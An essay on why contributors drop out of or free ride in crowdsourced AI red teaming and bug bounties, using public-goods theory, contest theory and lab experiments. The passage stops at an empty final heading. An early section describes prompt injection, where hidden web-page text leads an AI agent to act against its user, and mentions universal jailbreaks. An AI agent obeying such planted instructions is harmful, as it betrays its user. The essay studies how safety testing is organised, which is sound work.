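# Participation decay and free riding in crowdsourced red teaming and AI bug bounties

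## How the public is asked to test AI systems

Red teaming means deliberately trying to make a system fail or misbehave to find its weaknesses. Crowdsourced red teaming means inviting people from outside an AI developer to do this to its systems. A bug bounty is a standing offer to pay outsiders who report a qualifying flaw. Companies, governments and non-profits use both to find problems that a developer's own staff have missed.

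Most of these outsiders can stop participating whenever they like, which leads to two problems. Participation decay is a fall over time in the number of active contributors or in the effort each one makes. Free riding is benefiting from others' effort while contributing little or nothing. Safety testing is prone to free riding because a safer system is close to a public good, meaning that it is hard to exclude anyone from the benefit and one person's use does not reduce it for others. When a developer fixes a flaw, every user benefits, including those who never looked for one.

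### From sign-up to reward

A tester might suspect that an AI agent, a system that browses the web and takes actions for its user, will obey text that a stranger has planted on a web page. The tester would register with a bug bounty programme and read its scope, which is the list of systems and kinds of flaw that the organiser will accept. The Safety Bug Bounty that OpenAI (2026) opened in March covers this flaw, called prompt injection, in which instructions hidden in material an AI system reads make it act against its user's wishes. It excludes jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to do what its safeguards should prevent.

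The tester then writes a page with concealed instructions, sends the agent to it, checks the result, rewrites the page and tries again. One success proves little, because a language model can respond differently each time it receives the same input. OpenAI therefore accepts a prompt injection only if it works at least half the time. The organisers of a 2024 event at DEF CON, a yearly hacker conference, also asked for statistical proof, according to CSET (2024), a policy research centre at Georgetown University. They defined a flaw as behaviour that significantly violated the model card, the document in which a developer describes how the model should behave.

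Once the attack is reliable, the tester writes a report that explains how to repeat it and what harm it could do. The report then goes to triage, a review that classes it as valid, invalid or duplicate and ranks its severity. A duplicate describes a flaw that someone else has already reported, and bounties generally pay nothing for it, according to the framework for comparing programme designs in *The Current State of AI Bias Bounties* (Kucenko, Dennler and He, 2025). If the report is valid and new, the organiser pays.

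Testers do all the work before knowing whether they will be paid. *Bug Bounty Programs in the AI Era* (Oyama, Kamba and Ota, 2026) includes this in an economic model of software bounties, in which a researcher joins only if the expected payoff covers the cost of taking part. In a hypothetical example, a tester with a one in five chance of being the first to report a $1,000 flaw has an expected payoff of $200, or $20 an hour for ten hours' work. If more rivals join and the chance drops to one in ten, the expected payoff falls to $10 an hour.

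### Four arrangements

The process varies widely between organisers. Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, reviewed 228 AI red-teaming exercises and methods, 38 of them manual. Time limits typically ran from thirty minutes to two weeks, and incentives for participants ranged from fixed payment and prize money to appeals to contribute to AI safety. Most schemes that recruit outsiders resemble one of four arrangements.

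| Arrangement | Who may join | Reward | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open event | Almost anyone, subject to light conditions such as age or residence | Often none beyond the experience; sometimes prizes | Hours to weeks |
| Timed prize competition | Usually anyone who registers | Prizes from a fixed pool | Days to a few months |
| Standing bounty | Anyone who registers or applies | A payment for each valid new report | No end date |
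| Invitation-only programme | People the organiser has vetted | Bounties, often larger, or a contract | A short campaign or no end date |

Open events can have very few entry requirements. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot exercise that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) held in 2024, in which any US resident aged eighteen or over could enrol in the online qualifier. A prize competition can be just as open, but its participants compete for the same prize money. Gray Swan, a company that tests models for AI developers, launched one in October 2026 with $300,000 in prizes and new attack scenarios every week, according to *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026).

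The word "bounty" is used for both standing programmes and time-limited contests. Kucenko and colleagues found five "bias bounties", which reward people for reporting unfair behaviour in AI systems, and all five were contests. The difference matters when studying who keeps participating, because a contest ends for everyone on its closing date, while a tester who goes quiet in a standing bounty may or may not have left.

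Invitation-only programmes admit fewer people but vet their skill. OpenAI (2026) made its biology bounty an ongoing private programme in July. Applicants give their name, affiliation and experience, and sign a non-disclosure agreement if accepted. They then look for universal jailbreaks, which are single inputs that work across many requests. In ordinary software security, GitHub (2026) has added a permanent invitation-only tier to its bounty, with higher payouts and faster responses for researchers who consistently do high-quality work.

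Testers also move between arrangements. Humane Intelligence, a non-profit that organises public testing, chose the red teamers for a later in-person exercise from the thirty highest scorers in the NIST pilot. Gray Swan invites strong performers from its public platform to paid engagements. Someone who looks only at the public programme's records may be unable to tell testers who moved on to such work from those who gave up.

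### Why organisers want outsiders

The practice is older than generative AI. The US military coined the term "red team" for members of its own forces who played the enemy in wargames, and computer security later borrowed it (Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues, 2024, *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge*). From the mid-2000s, software companies released products faster, tested them less beforehand and relied more on outsiders to report faults. By the early 2010s, Google and Facebook were paying for such reports (Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest*). Twitter ran the first bias bounty in 2021, and the first public red-teaming event for generative AI took place at DEF CON in 2023.

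The simplest reason to invite the public is to have more testers. A generative model accepts nearly any text and can return nearly any text, and its developer can only partly predict how customers will use it. Singh and colleagues, who interviewed 26 practitioners and participants, report that this open-endedness is partly why such models are hard to evaluate by conventional means. No staff team can try more than a small fraction of the possibilities. Organisers call their goal coverage, meaning the share of a system's possible failures, uses, languages and user groups that testing has reached.

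Adding testers helps less if they all try the same things. When Microsoft announced an alliance of external red teams, it argued that finding many of the most serious failures takes specialist, multilingual or regional knowledge that no single internal team can fully reproduce. Kennedy and colleagues also criticise in-house teams as too uniform and say they favour the developer's own categories of harm over those that users might name. Both had something to promote, since Microsoft was recruiting and several of Kennedy's co-authors work for Humane Intelligence. But the history of social media supports their argument. Gillespie and colleagues point out that platforms that first relied on their own employees to judge harmful content often underestimated the harms that women and minorities faced.

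The third attraction of public testing is independence from the developer, though this independence is only partial. Gillespie and colleagues note that employees may be unable to refuse a testing request, or to voice concerns in public without breaching a non-disclosure agreement. Outsiders do not depend on the developer for a salary. However, the organiser still writes the scope and the instructions, and Feffer and colleagues argue that instructions implicitly limit which harms an exercise can reveal. Singh and colleagues add that public events let people judge only systems that a company has already built.

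Losing testers damages these aims unequally. If a tenth of the testers leave at random, the programme loses about a tenth of its attempts and keeps roughly the same mix of people. If that tenth includes all the Tamil speakers, the programme loses just as many attempts and also stops testing in Tamil. The Algorithmic Justice League (AJL), which studies harm from automated systems, concluded from its research on bounties that extending them to such harms would take serious effort to recruit and retain diverse contributors and to pay them fairly.

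### Three ways to lose a tester

People say that a programme is "losing contributors" when any of three things has happened. Some people sign up and never start. Some start and then stop. Others stay but do less, perhaps trying one attack a month where they once tried ten a week. The total effort in any week depends on all three:

effort = people registered × share who ever start × share of starters still active × hours per active tester

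Suppose that 1,000 people register, 40 per cent try at least one attack, half of those are still active in the fifth week, and each active tester works six hours that week. The programme then receives 1,000 × 0.4 × 0.5 × 6 = 1,200 hours of testing that week. Halving the share who start, the share who remain or the hours each person gives would cut the total to 600, but each problem would need a different remedy. A friendlier first task might help people who never begin, but it would not help experienced testers who are tired of receiving nothing for flaws that someone else has already reported.

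Only stopping and doing less count as participation decay, because people who never began were never active. The choice of starting group therefore changes the result considerably. In the example, the 200 people active in week five represent a loss of 80 per cent from the 1,000 who registered, but 50 per cent from the 400 who began. Readers can't easily interpret a retention figure unless they know which group it starts from.

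Membership figures are even weaker evidence of active testing. Gray Swan's community grew to about 15,000 people, which the company measures by participation in its channel on the chat service Discord. Its chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, told Kahn that this number has not fallen, but only because the company has worked hard to keep people engaged. He also said that the pool of people able and willing to red team frontier models has shrunk. Both statements can be true because people can stay in the channel without red teaming.

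The number of participants and the effort each one makes can move in opposite directions. In Oyama and colleagues' model, a higher cost of taking part drives out some expert researchers, and those who remain search harder because they face fewer rivals, but total search effort still falls. This is a theoretical result about software bounties, and it assumes that researchers weigh costs against expected rewards, but it shows why a study of decay needs to track people and effort separately.

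### Why fewer reports need not mean fewer testers

Reports are easy to count, so a falling count is often the first sign of trouble an organiser sees. The count may be falling because testers have left, but it may also be falling because the easy flaws are gone, the system has improved, or testers have turned to a newer target.

Reports can fall steeply even if no tester leaves or slows down, because fewer flaws remain to be found. If a system has 100 flaws and a fixed group of testers finds a tenth of the remaining ones each week, they report 10 flaws in the first week, 9 in the second and about 5 in the eighth. Real flaws also differ in difficulty, and testers tend to find the easy ones first, which makes the early drop sharper. This depletion is one possible cause of front-loading, the bunching of reports in the first weeks after a programme opens.

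An improved system has a similar effect on the count. Fredrikson told Kahn that AI companies have made their models substantially more robust since Gray Swan's first competition in 2024. Testing now centres on agents, and he attributes the smaller pool of capable testers to this change, because setting up an attack on an agent takes more technical skill than fooling a chatbot did. In that case, the harder target and the loss of testers are parts of the same process, and it would be a mistake to treat them as competing explanations.

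Organisers often redirect testers' attention. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* that OpenAI's security bounty now sets aside bonus money for short campaigns on newly launched features. OpenAI's biology programme ended testing of GPT-5.5 on 27 July 2026 and kept only GPT-5.6 in scope. Reports on the older model should stop after that date even if every tester stays. Rule changes can also reduce the number of reports without any tester leaving. Immunefi, a bounty platform for software, limits new researchers to one report a day until they earn their first payment, according to Oyama and colleagues.

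To tell these causes apart, an analyst would need a log of all attempts, including failed ones, with an anonymous identifier for each tester, the date, the exact system version and the triage outcome. The key measure is the attack success rate, which is successful attacks divided by all attempts. If testers have left, attempts fall while the success rate of those who remain stays roughly steady. The average rate may rise if the least skilled leave first, so the analyst should follow the same individuals over time rather than compare averages. If the easy flaws are gone, attempts on an unchanged system stay steady, but the success rate drops and duplicates make up a larger share of reports.

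Improvements to the AI system also lower the success rate, so the organiser needs a further check to identify them. The organiser can run a fixed set of old attacks against both the earlier and the current version. This will detect repairs to known weaknesses, though the developer may have blocked those particular attacks and little else. A stronger test would randomly assign testers to the two versions and compare how often they find something new.

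A shift of attention to other programmes is the hardest to detect from inside one programme, because the evidence is in other companies' records. A platform that hosts many bounties could follow the same account from one to the next, but a company that runs its own programme sees only that the person has stopped reporting and would have to ask them why.

Annual totals cannot show whether participation decays. Microsoft paid 562 researchers for 2,531 eligible reports to its security bounties in the year to June 2026, up from 344 researchers the year before, according to eSecurity Planet's *Microsoft Bug Bounty Payouts Reach $20 Million as Researcher Participation Surges*. The article attributes the increase to a wider range of eligible targets and to AI-driven reports. Greater enthusiasm among testers may also have contributed, but the totals leave out everyone who searched and earned nothing,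 so they can't be used to calculate a success rate or a dropout rate.

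## The theory of free riding and prize contests

Counts of testers and reports can show that people have stopped testing. Explaining why they stop, or never start, requires knowing what they give up to test and what they get in return. Two economic theories apply here. The theory of public goods deals with people who give something up for a benefit that everyone enjoys, and contest theory deals with people who put effort into competing for a prize that only some will win.

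### When everyone shares the benefit

Suppose ten people use the same AI system. An hour of testing costs the tester $30 in time and produces $100 of benefit, which the ten users share equally. The tester gets back $10 and so loses $20. If all ten test for an hour, each receives $100 and spends $30, for a gain of $70. But a person who does nothing while the other nine test gains $90. Each person does better by not testing, whatever the others do, and if all ten follow that reasoning, each gains nothing instead of $70.

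In *The Logic of Collective Action*, Olson (1965) based a theory of groups on the conflict between individual and common interest, and concluded that larger groups fall further short of the best supply of a shared good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* lists three conditions that produce this conflict: each person's benefit depends mainly on what others contribute, each person loses more by contributing than they gain from their own contribution, and one person's choice has little effect on what others choose. It also distinguishes cases where some people produce the good and others ride free from cases where nobody produces it, so there is a free-rider problem but no free riders. An unpaid testing programme that nobody joins is an example of the second.

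Olson's claim about size can hold for two reasons. The first is that each user's share of the benefit shrinks as the group grows. If users divide a fixed $100, a tester in a group of three gets $33 and will test, while a tester in a group of four gets $25 and will not. This reason does not apply to a safety fix, because protecting one user takes nothing from the rest. The second reason is that the value of the work left undone grows with the group, even though the tester's incentive stays the same. If every user gains $10 from an hour of testing, the hour is worth $10,000 to a group of 1,000, but the tester still gets only $10.

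Corchón's *The theory of contests* surveys models in which groups, such as lobbies, compete with each other. If the groups are competing for a pure public good, and each member finds every further hour harder than the last, the larger group puts in more total effort even though each member does less. Smaller groups can do better when the winners have to split the prize. A fix that protects everyone is closer to a pure public good, so having many users is not in itself a reason to expect less testing overall.

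In the example, people either test for an hour or do nothing. Bergstrom, Blume and Varian (1986), in *On the private provision of public goods*, let people choose how much to give and proved that, under weak assumptions, there is exactly one equilibrium, meaning a set of choices in which nobody would gain by changing only their own. When people have the same tastes but different wealth, those below a certain threshold of wealth give nothing and those above it give exactly the excess, as Faias, Moreno-García and Myles (2020) explain in *Bergstrom, Blume, and Varian*. If we replace wealth with spare hours and set the threshold at ten, a person with fourteen spare hours tests for four, and a person with eight doesn't test at all.

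As the number of potential contributors grows, only the richest give. Faias and colleagues credit this result to James Andreoni. The theory therefore predicts that a small share of contributors will do a large share of the work, even among people who care equally about safety. Bergstrom, Blume and Varian also analysed how far government provision of a good displaces private giving. By the same logic, volunteers who care only about the total amount of testing would cut back somewhat if the developer hired more testers.

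### Total effort, best shot and weakest link

The expected amount of free riding also depends on how individual efforts combine. *System Reliability and Free Riding* (Varian, 2004) compares three cases, using city walls as an illustration. Under total effort, safety depends on the sum of everyone's work, as when all the builders add to one wall. Under weakest link, it depends on the smallest effort, because attackers come over at the lowest point. Under best shot, it depends on the largest effort, as when a city has several walls and only the highest one matters.

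A numerical example shows how the results differ. Ana and Ben each gain $1,000 if a system works. An hour of testing costs Ana $20 and Ben $50. The chance that the system works is 1 − e^(−h/10), where h is the number of hours that count, so each extra hour helps less than the one before. Working alone, each would stop when the next hour cost more than it was worth. Ana would stop after about 16 hours, with an 80 per cent chance that the system works, and Ben after about 7 hours, with a 50 per cent chance.

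If the hours add up, Ben has no reason to add to Ana's 16, so Ana does all the work. Her 16 hours are still too few, because the best amount is 23 hours when Ben's benefit is counted as well as hers. The outcome is the same under best shot. Under weakest link, Ana stops at 7 hours because anything beyond Ben's effort is wasted, and both may do even less if each expects little of the other.

| Case | Safety depends on | Who works | Effect of adding people |
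|---|---|---|---|
| Total effort | The sum of all efforts | The person with the most to gain relative to cost | Helps if a newcomer has lower costs |
| Best shot | The largest single effort | The person with the most to gain relative to cost | Helps if a newcomer has lower costs |
| Weakest link | The smallest effort | Everyone, at the level of the person with the least to gain relative to cost | Hurts if a newcomer has higher costs |

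When testers try attacks more or less at random, total effort describes the search for flaws better than best shot does, even though one success is enough to reveal a flaw. Forty attempts by one person are then as useful as four attempts by each of ten people. Best shot fits flaws that require sustained work by one person. If an attack on an AI agent takes a week to build, ten people who each spend half a day will probably not find it.

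Coverage most resembles Varian's weakest-link case. Attackers choose where to strike, so a model that hundreds of people have tested in English and nobody has tested in Tamil may be only about as safe as its Tamil safeguards. The match is loose, because the weakest link in Varian's case is the person who makes the least effort, whereas here it is the area that receives the least. Still, the comparison explains why losing a programme's few Tamil speakers does more damage than losing the same number of English speakers.

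### When one volunteer is enough

A user who stumbles on a jailbreak faces a different decision, because they already know about the flaw and one report is enough for the developer to act. *Volunteer's Dilemma* (Diekmann, 1985) models this kind of situation. Each member of a group decides whether to make a sacrifice without knowing what the others will do. If at least one person does, everyone benefits, and if nobody does, everyone loses. Doing nothing is not always the better choice, because a person who was sure that nobody else would report the flaw should report it.

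Suppose that a fix is worth $50 to each user and that reporting takes $10 of time, so that the cost is one fifth of the benefit. Reporting leaves a user with $40 for certain. Staying silent leaves the user with $50 if anyone else reports and nothing otherwise. If every user stays silent with the same probability q, the equilibrium is the value of q at which the two choices are worth the same:

40 = 50 × (1 − q^(n−1)), so q^(n−1) = 0.2

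The chance that all n users stay silent is q^n, which equals 0.2^(n/(n−1)). In a group of two, each user stays silent 20 per cent of the time, and the chance that neither reports is 4 per cent. In a group of ten, each stays silent about 84 per cent of the time, and the chance that nobody reports is about 17 per cent, even though the developer receives 1.6 reports on average. The chance that nobody reports rises with group size but never exceeds 20 per cent at this cost. Each user's expected gain is $40 in a group of any size, the same as the gain from always reporting.

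These percentages illustrate a mechanism but are poor forecasts, because they hold only if everyone randomises in the same way and knows the odds. Guha (2020) shows in *Revisiting the volunteer's dilemma* that if people dislike not knowing the odds, the chance of success may fall as small groups grow but reaches certainty in larger groups, where some members always volunteer and others never do. In a laboratory experiment by Kopányi-Peuker (2018), reported in *Yes, I'll do it*, behaviour also departed from the equilibrium prediction.

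### What a prize changes

A prize gives testers a benefit that they don't have to share with people who didn't take part. Olson proposed a similar remedy for free riding, which was to attach a private benefit to taking part, as trade unions do when they offer members cheaper insurance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this his "by-product" theory. Unlike union members, testers compete for the benefit, so each person's chance of getting it depends on how many others take part.

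Economists often analyse this with the Tullock contest, which takes its name from the economist Gordon Tullock. Each contestant's chance of winning equals that person's share of everyone's effort, so someone who puts in $200 of time out of a total of $1,000 wins with a probability of 20 per cent. If the prize is V, a contestant's own effort is x and total effort is X, the expected profit is V × x/X − x. Contestants add effort until another dollar of it raises their expected winnings by exactly a dollar, which happens when V × (X − x)/X² = 1. With n identical contestants, X is nx, and the equation gives:

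effort per contestant = (n − 1)V/n²

expected profit per contestant = V/n²

A prize of $10,000 then produces these results.

| Entrants | Effort each | Total effort | Expected profit each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $2,500 | $5,000 | $2,500 |
| 10 | $900 | $9,000 | $100 |
| 20 | $475 | $9,500 | $25 |
| 100 | $99 | $9,900 | $1 |

As more people enter, each puts in less effort because the chance of winning shrinks, but total effort keeps rising towards the value of the prize. If it costs $25 to enter, perhaps in time spent registering and reading the rules, people stop joining at 20 entrants, even if thousands more are invited, because the expected profit then only just covers that cost.

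The cost of entry also includes the value of what a tester could do instead. In Corchón's version, people choose between the contest and another activity, and they enter until both pay the same. If a rival bounty raised the value of a tester's alternative from $25 to $100, the number of entrants would drop from 20 to 10, but total effort would fall only from $9,500 to $9,000 because the remaining ten would each nearly double their effort. Oyama and colleagues' model of software bounties has the same pattern. A programme can therefore lose half its participants and keep almost all of the total effort, as long as the people who leave are no different from those who stay.

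In practice, contestants usually differ in how much effort costs them. Corchón's survey also covers this case, in which the less efficient may put in no effort, even when entry is free. Against two rivals with equal costs, a tester gives up only if the same work costs the tester at least twice as much. Against nine such rivals, a cost 12.5 per cent higher is enough. A beginner who discovers during a competition that many others are slightly faster may therefore have good reason to quit, and effort then concentrates among the most skilled even though no one has lost interest.

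A contest that depends more on chance attracts more people but gets less total effort from them. In a more general form of the contest, effort may count for less, so that someone who works four times as hard only doubles their weight in the draw. With the same $10,000 prize and $25 entry cost, this contest has room for 200 entrants instead of 20, but their combined effort is only about $5,000. This is another reason not to judge a programme by how many people have signed up.

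These calculations assume that contestants judge their chances correctly. *Overconfidence in Tullock Contests* (2025) examines players who overestimate how much their own effort matters, and finds that the effect depends on the number of players and how overconfident they are. Suppose each contestant believes a dollar of their own effort counts double. With two contestants, each puts in about $2,200, less than the $2,500 in the table, because both think they are comfortably ahead. With ten, each puts in about $1,490 instead of $900, expecting a profit of about $330 but losing $490 on average. These ten contestants would have reason to leave once they learned their real odds, so overconfidence could cause both high activity in the first round and a drop in the second.

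### When only the first report earns money

Because duplicates earn nothing, a standing bounty pushes testers towards flaws that are easy to find. Suppose two flaws each carry a $1,000 bounty, and searching for either one costs $100 of time. A searcher has a 50 per cent chance of finding the easy flaw and a 2 per cent chance of finding the hard one. Everyone who finds a flaw is equally likely to be first.

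A lone searcher can expect $500 from the easy flaw. With nine searchers, the expected reward is about $111 each, and a tenth would push it just below the $100 cost, so nine people search. On average, between four and five of them find the flaw, and all but one of their reports are duplicates. Nobody looks for the hard flaw, because even a lone searcher could expect only $20. The organiser would have to offer at least $5,000 to attract the first person. A single reward for all flaws can thus produce many duplicate reports of easy flaws while hard ones go untested, even when the programme has plenty of participants.

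The rule also rewards speed. A tester who spends another day measuring how often an attack works risks losing the whole bounty to someone who reports it today. *Crowdsourcing from Hackers* models a firm that offers a bounty to hackers who might otherwise exploit a flaw. It finds that policies to cut duplicate reports can lower the firm's payoff, and that in some cases the firm should reduce the reward as the crowd grows.

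### Why a large crowd can still help

Earlier economists reasoned that the organiser of a research tournament might prefer a small field because each entrant does less as the field grows, and some recommended admitting only two competitors. Terwiesch and Xu (2008), in *Innovation Contests, Open Innovation, and Multiagent Problem Solving*, argue that this advice fails when the organiser cares about the best answer and cannot predict who will produce it. A sales manager wants a good total from the whole team, but a research department would rather have one outstanding idea and a hundred bad ones than 101 good ideas.

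Their model covers three kinds of problem. In trial-and-error problems, nobody can tell how well a solution will work before trying it. In ideation problems, solvers are equally able and the organiser's taste decides who wins. In expertise-based problems, success depends on skill and effort, with no element of chance. In all three, each solver puts in less effort as the number of solvers grows. Even so, when only the best answer matters, open entry is always the best policy for trial-and-error and ideation problems. It is also best for expertise-based problems if skill varies enough among solvers relative to the return on effort, because a larger group is more likely to include someone exceptional.

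Much jailbreaking resembles trial and error. In a trial-and-error model, each solver's number of attempts follows the same formula as effort in the Tullock contest. Attempts by different people add up, so four by one person and six by another are worth ten by a single person. Total attempts therefore rise with the number of entrants, but with diminishing returns. If an attempt costs $1 and the prize is $10,000, going from 2 entrants to 10 adds 4,000 attempts, while going from 10 to 100 adds only 900.

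The model fits red teaming badly in two ways. Its trial-and-error case assumes that a solver learns nothing from one attempt that would improve the next, but red teamers constantly revise attacks that almost worked. The model also assumes that the organiser wants a single best solution, while a developer wants to hear about many different failures. This second difference probably makes variety among testers more valuable than the model implies, because a second-best attack is still useful if it exposes a different weakness.

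The case for open entry also depends on bad submissions doing little harm. Terwiesch and Xu find that if the organiser cares about the average quality of submissions, open entry is not the best policy for any of the three kinds of problem. An organiser whose staff must read every report is partly in that position. If only the best submission matters, then in their model the organiser should charge no entry fee for trial-and-error or ideation problems, and may gain by covering some of the solvers' fixed costs. For AI testing, that could mean giving testers free access to the model and ready-made tools.

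### Who rides free in AI testing

The phrase "free rider" suggests a member of the public, like the one in the ten-user example, who enjoys a safer system and leaves the testing to others. For most users this choice is reasonable, since an hour of unskilled testing may produce very little. The loss to safety comes from people who could find something important but have no private reason to try.

A company can also free ride, by accepting findings from volunteers that it would otherwise have had to pay for. A company that pays a bounty is buying something, so it is not free riding even if it profits. Gal-Or, Hydari and Telang (2024) modelled bounties as a game between vendors, ethical hackers and malicious hackers, and found that running a programme can raise a vendor's expected profit. In the basic Tullock contest, the organiser pays $10,000 for work that the ten contestants value at $9,000.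 If they are overconfident in the way described earlier, the organiser gets almost $15,000 of work for the same prize. Much of the free labour in a prize competition may therefore come from contestants' overconfidence.

Companies may also do less testing themselves because they know that others will follow. Varian shows that when one party acts first and the other can see what it did, total effort is no higher than when both choose at once. If Ana is a developer testing before release and Ben is the public, the developer expects to gain $478 after costs by doing its 16 hours of testing, but $500 by doing nothing and letting the public put in Ben's 7 hours. It therefore prefers to leave the work to the public, and the chance that the system works falls from 80 per cent to 50 per cent. Varian's remedy is to make the party with the lowest cost of preventing failure pay for the harm to others.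 With a $1,000 penalty if the system fails, the developer would test for 23 hours, the best amount for both of them.

Rival developers can also free ride on each other. If an attack on one company's model also works on another's, a published finding lets the second company repair its model without paying for the search. Each company then has some reason to wait for the others to search, although a company whose model has unusual weaknesses would learn little by waiting.

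Contestants can also free ride by copying a known attack, which raises the count of successful attacks without improving coverage. Suppose a competition splits $1,000 equally among everyone who breaks a model, and inventing a new attack takes $300 of work. An inventor who succeeds alone makes $700. If four others copy the method, each of the five receives $200 and the inventor loses $100. Anyone who foresees this will keep the method secret or not bother to invent one.

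Paying only the first person to report a flaw protects them from copiers, but it also discourages honest testers, who go unpaid if someone else reports the same flaw first. More lenient rules reward copying, because an organiser who receives two similar reports often can't tell whether one was copied or both testers found the flaw independently.

### People who test for fun, learning or reputation

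In the arguments so far, testing is work that people do only for money or for a safer system. Many people also enjoy it, learn from it or hope to become known for it, so several assumptions behind those arguments fail.

One assumption in the theory of free riding is that people care about their contribution only because it adds to the total. Bernheim (1986), in *On the Voluntary and Involuntary Provision of Public Goods*, showed that this assumption has untenable implications and called for re-examining why people give. Bergstrom, Garratt and Leo (2017), in *Let Me, or Let George?*, add a "warm glow", the value a person places on being the one who does a good deed. Someone whose warm glow exceeds the cost of volunteering will volunteer at once, even if others are willing. In their experiment, 15 to 36 per cent of people behaved this way, depending on the cost and on whether volunteers received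 recognition.

People who would report a flaw regardless of what others do change the volunteer's dilemma. If they make up 15 per cent of users, the chance that a random group of 30 contains none of them is below 1 per cent, and it shrinks as the group grows. Bergstrom and colleagues conclude that such people are enough to overcome free riding unless the task needs widespread participation. Only one of them is needed to report a flaw that many users have seen, but testing a model thoroughly in forty languages takes a great many people, and a minority of enthusiasts may not include the people needed.

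Reputation is also a private benefit, but people compete for it. A leaderboard has only one first place, so contest theory applies again, with rank in place of money. A newcomer far down the table may give up for the same reason as a high-cost contestant. Sacks (2021) modelled goods such as open-source software and found that status seeking reduces free riding but can also lead people to contribute too much, because contributors get in each other's way. In AI testing, this could mean many impressive-looking reports about the same well-known weakness.

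Some motives other than money discourage people from contributing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a "sucker effect", in which people refuse to contribute because they resent others benefiting at their expense. A volunteer who learns that a wealthy company profits from unpaid reports might stop, even though the work still takes little effort and helps users.

Most of these models describe a single decision, so they explain who takes part better than why someone stops after a month. Enjoyment and learning can change over that time. In the earlier example, an hour of testing costs the tester $30 and brings back $10. If the tester also gets $25 worth of enjoyment from the hour, the net cost is $5 and the tester continues. Once the novelty wears off and the enjoyment is worth only $15, the net cost is $15, more than the $10 return, and the tester stops, although the system is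 no safer and the public benefit is just as large. A payment of $6 an hour would then be enough to keep the tester going, provided that being paid did not reduce the remaining enjoyment.

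## Experiments on group size, pay and giving over time

Economists have run laboratory games for decades to see how contributions change when people decide repeatedly how much to give. Other researchers have studied group tasks, Wikipedia and programming contests. None of these studies involved AI testing, so they offer possible reasons why testers might stop or do less, but can't be used to predict how many will.

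### The repeated public-goods game

In the standard game, each member of a group receives some tokens and privately decides how many to keep and how many to put into a common pot. Everyone then gets an equal return from the pot, whether or not they gave. Each player's earnings for the round are:

earnings = tokens received − tokens given + a × total tokens in the pot

The number a is what each member gets back from each token in the pot. It is below 1, so anyone who gives a token loses part of it. But a multiplied by the number of players is above 1, so the group as a whole gains.

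Many experiments use groups of four, give each player 20 tokens and set a at 0.4. If everyone gives everything, each player ends the round with 32 tokens, and if nobody gives, each has 20. A player who keeps all 20 while the other three give everything ends with 44, and the others get 24 each. A purely self-interested player therefore gives nothing. Repeating the game a known number of times does not change this prediction. Nobody has a reason to give in the last round, so giving in the round before cannot win cooperation later, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

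Complete free riding is a poor prediction of how people play the first round of a public goods experiment, but a much better one for the last round. Fehr and Gächter (2000), in *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, cite a survey of twelve such experiments in which players gave 40 to 60 per cent of their tokens on average at the start. In the final round, 73 per cent of the 1,042 players gave nothing.

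### Why giving falls

In *Why Free Ride?*, Andreoni (1988) tested two common explanations for why players give less over time. One was that players need several rounds to learn that keeping their tokens pays better. The other was that they know this from the start but give early to encourage others, then stop as the end approaches.

He had 70 economics undergraduates play ten rounds in groups of five, with 50 tokens each and *a* set at 0.5. Thirty of them, the "partners", stayed in the same group throughout. The other forty, the "strangers", changed groups every round and so had little to gain from encouraging others to give. The partners gave less than the strangers in every round, the opposite of what we would expect if strategy explained early giving. The partners' average fell from 24.1 tokens to 5.8, while the strangers' fell from 25.4 to 12.2.

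To test the learning explanation, Andreoni unexpectedly told half of the players after round ten that there was time for another ten rounds. The partners immediately returned to giving almost exactly what they had given in round one and kept doing so for the three extra rounds they actually played. The strangers' giving rose from 9.9 tokens to 14.5 but dropped to 5.3 two rounds later. People who had just learned that they earn more by keeping tokens would not forget it within minutes, so learning cannot be the whole explanation.

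Only fifteen partners, in three groups, went through the restart. The results of a replication, *Partners and strangers revisited* (1996), also did not fit simple learning, but unlike Andreoni's, they were compatible with strategic giving. Most later comparisons have found no significant difference between partners and strangers. Later research has therefore supported the case against learning more than the case against strategic giving.

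The restart suggests that people who have slowed down in a testing programme may not have lost interest for good, and that a new season or a new model might bring some of them back. However, Andreoni's players were still in the room, while an organiser first has to reach the people who have left.

Andreoni later blamed the decline on frustrated attempts at kindness. In *Social Preferences, Beliefs, and the Dynamics of Free Riding*, Fischbacher and Gächter (2010) examined how such frustration might spread by measuring how each person responds to what others give. They asked 140 students in Zurich to fill in a table showing how many of their 20 tokens they would give if the other three members of their group gave an average of 0, 1, 2, and so on up to 20. The answers affected what the students earned, so they had a reason to be truthful.

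Of the students, 55 per cent were conditional cooperators, meaning they gave more when others gave more. Another 23 per cent gave nothing, regardless of what others gave. As others gave more, 12 per cent raised their own giving up to a point and then lowered it. The remaining 10 per cent fitted no category.

The important detail is that most people matched the others only in part. The average answer in the tables was close to this line:

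own giving = 0.956 + 0.425 × average giving of the others

Suppose that everyone starts by giving 8 tokens, about the average in the first round, and expects the others to repeat whatever they did last time. Each person then gives 4.4 tokens in the second round, 2.8 in the third and 2.1 in the fourth. Giving falls, even though nobody has become more selfish or changed their rule, because each person wants to give somewhat less than they expect from the others and lowers that expectation after every drop.

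The same students also played ten rounds in groups that changed each time, guessing in every round what the others would give. Giving fell more slowly than in the example. Two reasons were that people only partly revised their guesses after each round and that they gave somewhat more than their tables implied. When Fischbacher and Gächter included both features in a simulation of the game, the simulated decline closely matched the real one.

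They also simulated players who revised their guesses in the same way but matched the others exactly. Giving stayed roughly level, so growing pessimism alone does not explain the fall. In another simulation, they replaced all the players with identical average ones, which removed the determined free riders. Giving still fell at nearly the same pace until the last few rounds, so a group can stop cooperating even if no one in it set out to free ride.

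If volunteer testers behave like this, their effort will depend on how much they think others are doing. A community channel that goes quiet could discourage volunteers who would have continued in a busy one. The same fall in activity might attract people who test for prize money, because they have a better chance of winning when fewer rivals are active.

### When players can punish free riders

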